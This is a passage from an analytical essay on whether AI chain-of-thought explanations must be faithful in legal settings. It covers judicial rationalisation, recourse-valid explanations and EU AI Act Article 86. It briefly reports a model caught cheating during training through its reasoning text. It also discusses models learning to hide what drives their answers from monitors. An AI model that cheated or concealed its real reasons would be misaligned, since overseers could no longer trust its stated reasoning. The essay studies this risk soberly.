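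The figure of 217 is probably too high. The researchers labelled 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and in 10 cases they found no reliance on faithfulness where GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o flagged this sample at its usual rate, it flagged about 22 papers, so nearly half of its flags were wrong by the researchers' standard. Most of the disagreements concerned papers that used reasoning text, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it explained the model.

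In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers relied on faithfulness, compared with 14 of 35 in medicine. The researchers ran extra checks for these fields, some of them manual, so mislabelling is less of a concern. But with only 13 papers in law and finance, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 5% to 54%.

They also give legal syllogism prompting as an example of chain of thought being presented as a way to make legal AI explainable. Jiang and Yang published it in 2023, before the period the survey covers, so it is probably not one of the three. Their claim depends on faithfulness if "explainable" means that the text shows why the model reached the verdict, but not if it means only that a lawyer can check the verdict.

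### A sound argument from any source

Some researchers hold that a good explanation of a correct answer is useful even if the model reached the answer another way. Barez and colleagues illustrate this view with a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis.

Legal practice gives this view a good deal of support. Clients pay advocates to argue for one side, and a judge can accept an argument without asking whether the advocate believes it. If a lawyer confirms that the statute in a model's draft exists and covers the facts, and then adopts the argument, the lawyer's justification doesn't depend on the model.

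Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations can lead people to trust a model too much and can hide systematic errors. This is a serious risk if readers skip checking the steps because the text is convincing, but the objection is weaker if a lawyer checks every step.

When the law leaves more than one outcome open, a sound argument for one outcome can't explain why a model chose it, because the model may also be able to write a sound argument for another. The models that Suttle and Lillis tested, for example, wrote arguments for both sides of appeals that had divided the judges.

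Sentencing raises the same problem, since a model can justify either four years or five when the law allows both. Posner would leave close cases to people for a related reason. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Bias, audits and prediction

Even incomplete reasoning text can help people monitor a model. Barez and colleagues also describe the view that a monitor can catch misconduct as long as some of it shows in the text. OpenAI's researchers, for example, read a model's reasoning and caught it cheating during training.

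Monitoring can reveal an improper influence, though it can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 draft judgments and finds 12 that give the defendant's rural household registration as a reason for a longer sentence. Those 12 need investigation. But if the influence appears in the written reasons for 60% of the judgments it affects, it affected about 20, and if it appears in 2%, it affected about 600. The auditor can't tell which from the text. Changing the registration and running the cases again would give a much better estimate, and this test doesn't require written reasons.

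Lawyers also read past judgments to predict future ones. With human judges, this can work even when the reasons are rationalisations, because lawyers will cite a published reason in the next case, and the judge has to follow it or explain why the case is different. A model has no access to its earlier judgment unless someone puts it in the prompt, so its stated reasons help with prediction only if they describe something stable about how it reaches its answers. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps with prediction, but the gains hardly carried over to ordinary changes in the question. A lawyer with access to the model would do better to run the client's case through it several times.

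### Judges who rationalise

Judges' reasons may not be faithful either. Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' opinions left out the sympathy that had affected their decisions.

Barez and colleagues give three replies, described earlier, to the objection that requiring faithfulness holds models to a higher standard than people. These replies are easier to assess if we separate how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it.

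The reply that people can be cross-examined against documents concerns only the justification. Documents can show that a judge or a model misread a contract, but not that sympathy swayed either of them. The reply supports checking a model's reasons but doesn't show that those reasons must be faithful.

The reply that training can teach a model to hide what drives its answers is about how the decision was made. But judges learn something similar, because their profession expects them to give legal reasons, whatever else influenced them. Posner calls the gap between how judges make decisions and how they justify them the "paradox of the official story", and points out that models learn from the justifications. A model that imitates judicial opinions could therefore learn to leave out what judges leave out, even if nobody trained it to hide anything.

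We can test a model's explanation by inspecting its internal states, but that doesn't show that every use requires a faithful explanation. A court that rents a commercial model may have no access to those states. It can still run the same case again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge who remembers the first hearing.

When written reasons are used to justify a decision, it seems right to expect both judges and models to give arguments that are sound and open to challenge. A stricter standard for models makes sense when it matters what caused the decision, because we can test what influences a model far more thoroughly than what influences a judge.

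### Persuasive opinions

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein raise a different challenge to machine-written reasons in *Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. They respond to lawyers and judges who propose using language models to interpret legal texts or even decide cases. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude entire case files and had it write judicial opinions. Grimmelman and colleagues criticise him for treating these opinions as authoritative because they read persuasively.

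They argue that society mostly accepts judges' opinions because those opinions are the product of a principled path from legal sources to a conclusion. Language models can produce similar text by a very different process, so a persuasive opinion no longer shows that anyone did the legal reasoning. They contrast this with computer code, which is useful if it runs correctly, however it was written. In their view, an opinion also needs the right kind of process behind it.

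They add that a model's answer must be reliable and must also measure the right thing. It is unreliable if a small change to the prompt or settings reverses it. But a model could answer "yes, that is landscaping" every time without reflecting how English speakers use the word, just as a perfectly conducted survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would still be a bad way to find the surface temperature of the sun.

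They seem right in their central point that persuasive text is not proof of a principled process. In one small example, GPT-3 gave the correct verdict of robbery but cited the article on fraud. Their claim that models produce legal rhetoric without legal reasoning goes further. A model could produce persuasive text with or without legal reasoning, and some of the tests in earlier sections found that written steps do affect a model's answer. The war crimes experiment also shows that a principled process is partly an ideal, which judges themselves don't always meet.

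Grimmelman and colleagues compare model-based interpretation with trademark surveys and corpus linguistics. They do not argue that only people can judge. Courts already accept trademark surveys as evidence of how consumers understand a name. Proponents of corpus linguistics, which looks up how people use a word in large collections of text, are still trying to get it accepted. Courts could in principle come to accept a model in the same way, based on evidence about its method rather than the quality of its prose.

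### True reasons that don't help

People who lose a case or have an application refused often want to know what to do next, and a reason can be true and legally correct without helping them. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for US public housing that has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, explained the refusal by citing the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

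In this study, a fixed set of rules makes the decision and the language model only explains it. Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. This can be worked out from the rules. List every independent reason for the refusal as a set of facts. The explanation must cite at least one fact from each set:

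```
Reasons for refusal:      {assets}   {home}

Cites assets              misses {home}      →  still refused
Cites assets and home     covers both        →  could succeed
```

If every reason involves the same fact, citing that fact is enough to give recourse. This was true of only one of the seven rule systems tested, the one that controls access to software projects. In the other six, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, a single correct reason almost never gave recourse when several applied.

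Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models. When several reasons applied, the share of recourse-valid explanations ranged from 23% for the worst model to 99% for the best. Leading commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 92%, but their average fell to 84% when four or more independent reasons applied.

Checking whether the stated reason was true did not help predict whether acting on the explanation would work. When a recourse-valid explanation and an invalid one were picked at random, the truth check scored the valid one higher 49% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-6 Luna, acting as judge, scored the valid one higher 62% of the time when it rated whether the reasons were correct, and 97% of the time when it rated whether acting on them would work.

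The simplest remedy was to tell the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. But even a recourse-valid explanation may not suggest the right change. When three small models told applicants what to change, making exactly those changes reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. The applications were artificial combinations of facts under simplified rules, so these figures don't measure how often real applicants receive useless advice.

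The housing example also shows a weakness in counterfactual tests. Removing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so someone who tests one fact at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, an appellant who defeats only one of two independent grounds for a judgment still loses. A model's written reasons may include only one ground, stated accurately and supported by a sound argument, but the appellant needs to know about both.

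### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. *Recital 61* of the Act lists the risks as bias, errors and opacity. According to the European Commission's guidance, *Administration of justice and democratic processes* (AI Act Service Desk), a system that drafts the reasoning part of a judgment is high-risk. A tool that only improves the style of a judge's own draft is not high-risk, and neither is one that only points out factual questions the draft has not addressed.

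The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces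 the article's wording.

This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium. The 2026 amendments kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. In December 2026, a litigant could argue that the right exists because the Act already lists court systems. A court could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules apply. The amended text doesn't clearly settle the question.

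Article 86 does not expressly require a model's reasoning to be faithful. The explanation of the system's role must be true, but that explanation concerns the court's procedure, and a court can usually tell from its own records whether the system proposed the verdict or only drafted reasons for one the judge had already reached.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" is harder to interpret. It could mean only the legal grounds, in which case a sound justification may be enough. If it also covers whatever actually produced the outcome, a court would have to disclose any irrelevant characteristic that lengthened a defendant's sentence. A court that only passed on the model's syllogism could then break the law without knowing it.

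The purpose of the right favours the more demanding reading. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that it must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that leaves out a discriminatory influence is a poor basis for a discrimination complaint, and an applicant who isn't told of a second ground for refusal may fail to address it when applying again.

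The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has its own right to an explanation, and an essay published by AlgoSoc argues that this right still overshadows Article 86. Arunkumar notes that data protection law requires meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. That wording comes closer to requiring an account of how the system really works, although it doesn't mention chains of thought either.

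Barez and colleagues worry that developers could cite evidence of unfaithful reasoning to disclaim responsibility for misleading explanations. They argue instead that because this evidence now makes the risk foreseeable, providers should have to tell users about it and work to reduce it.
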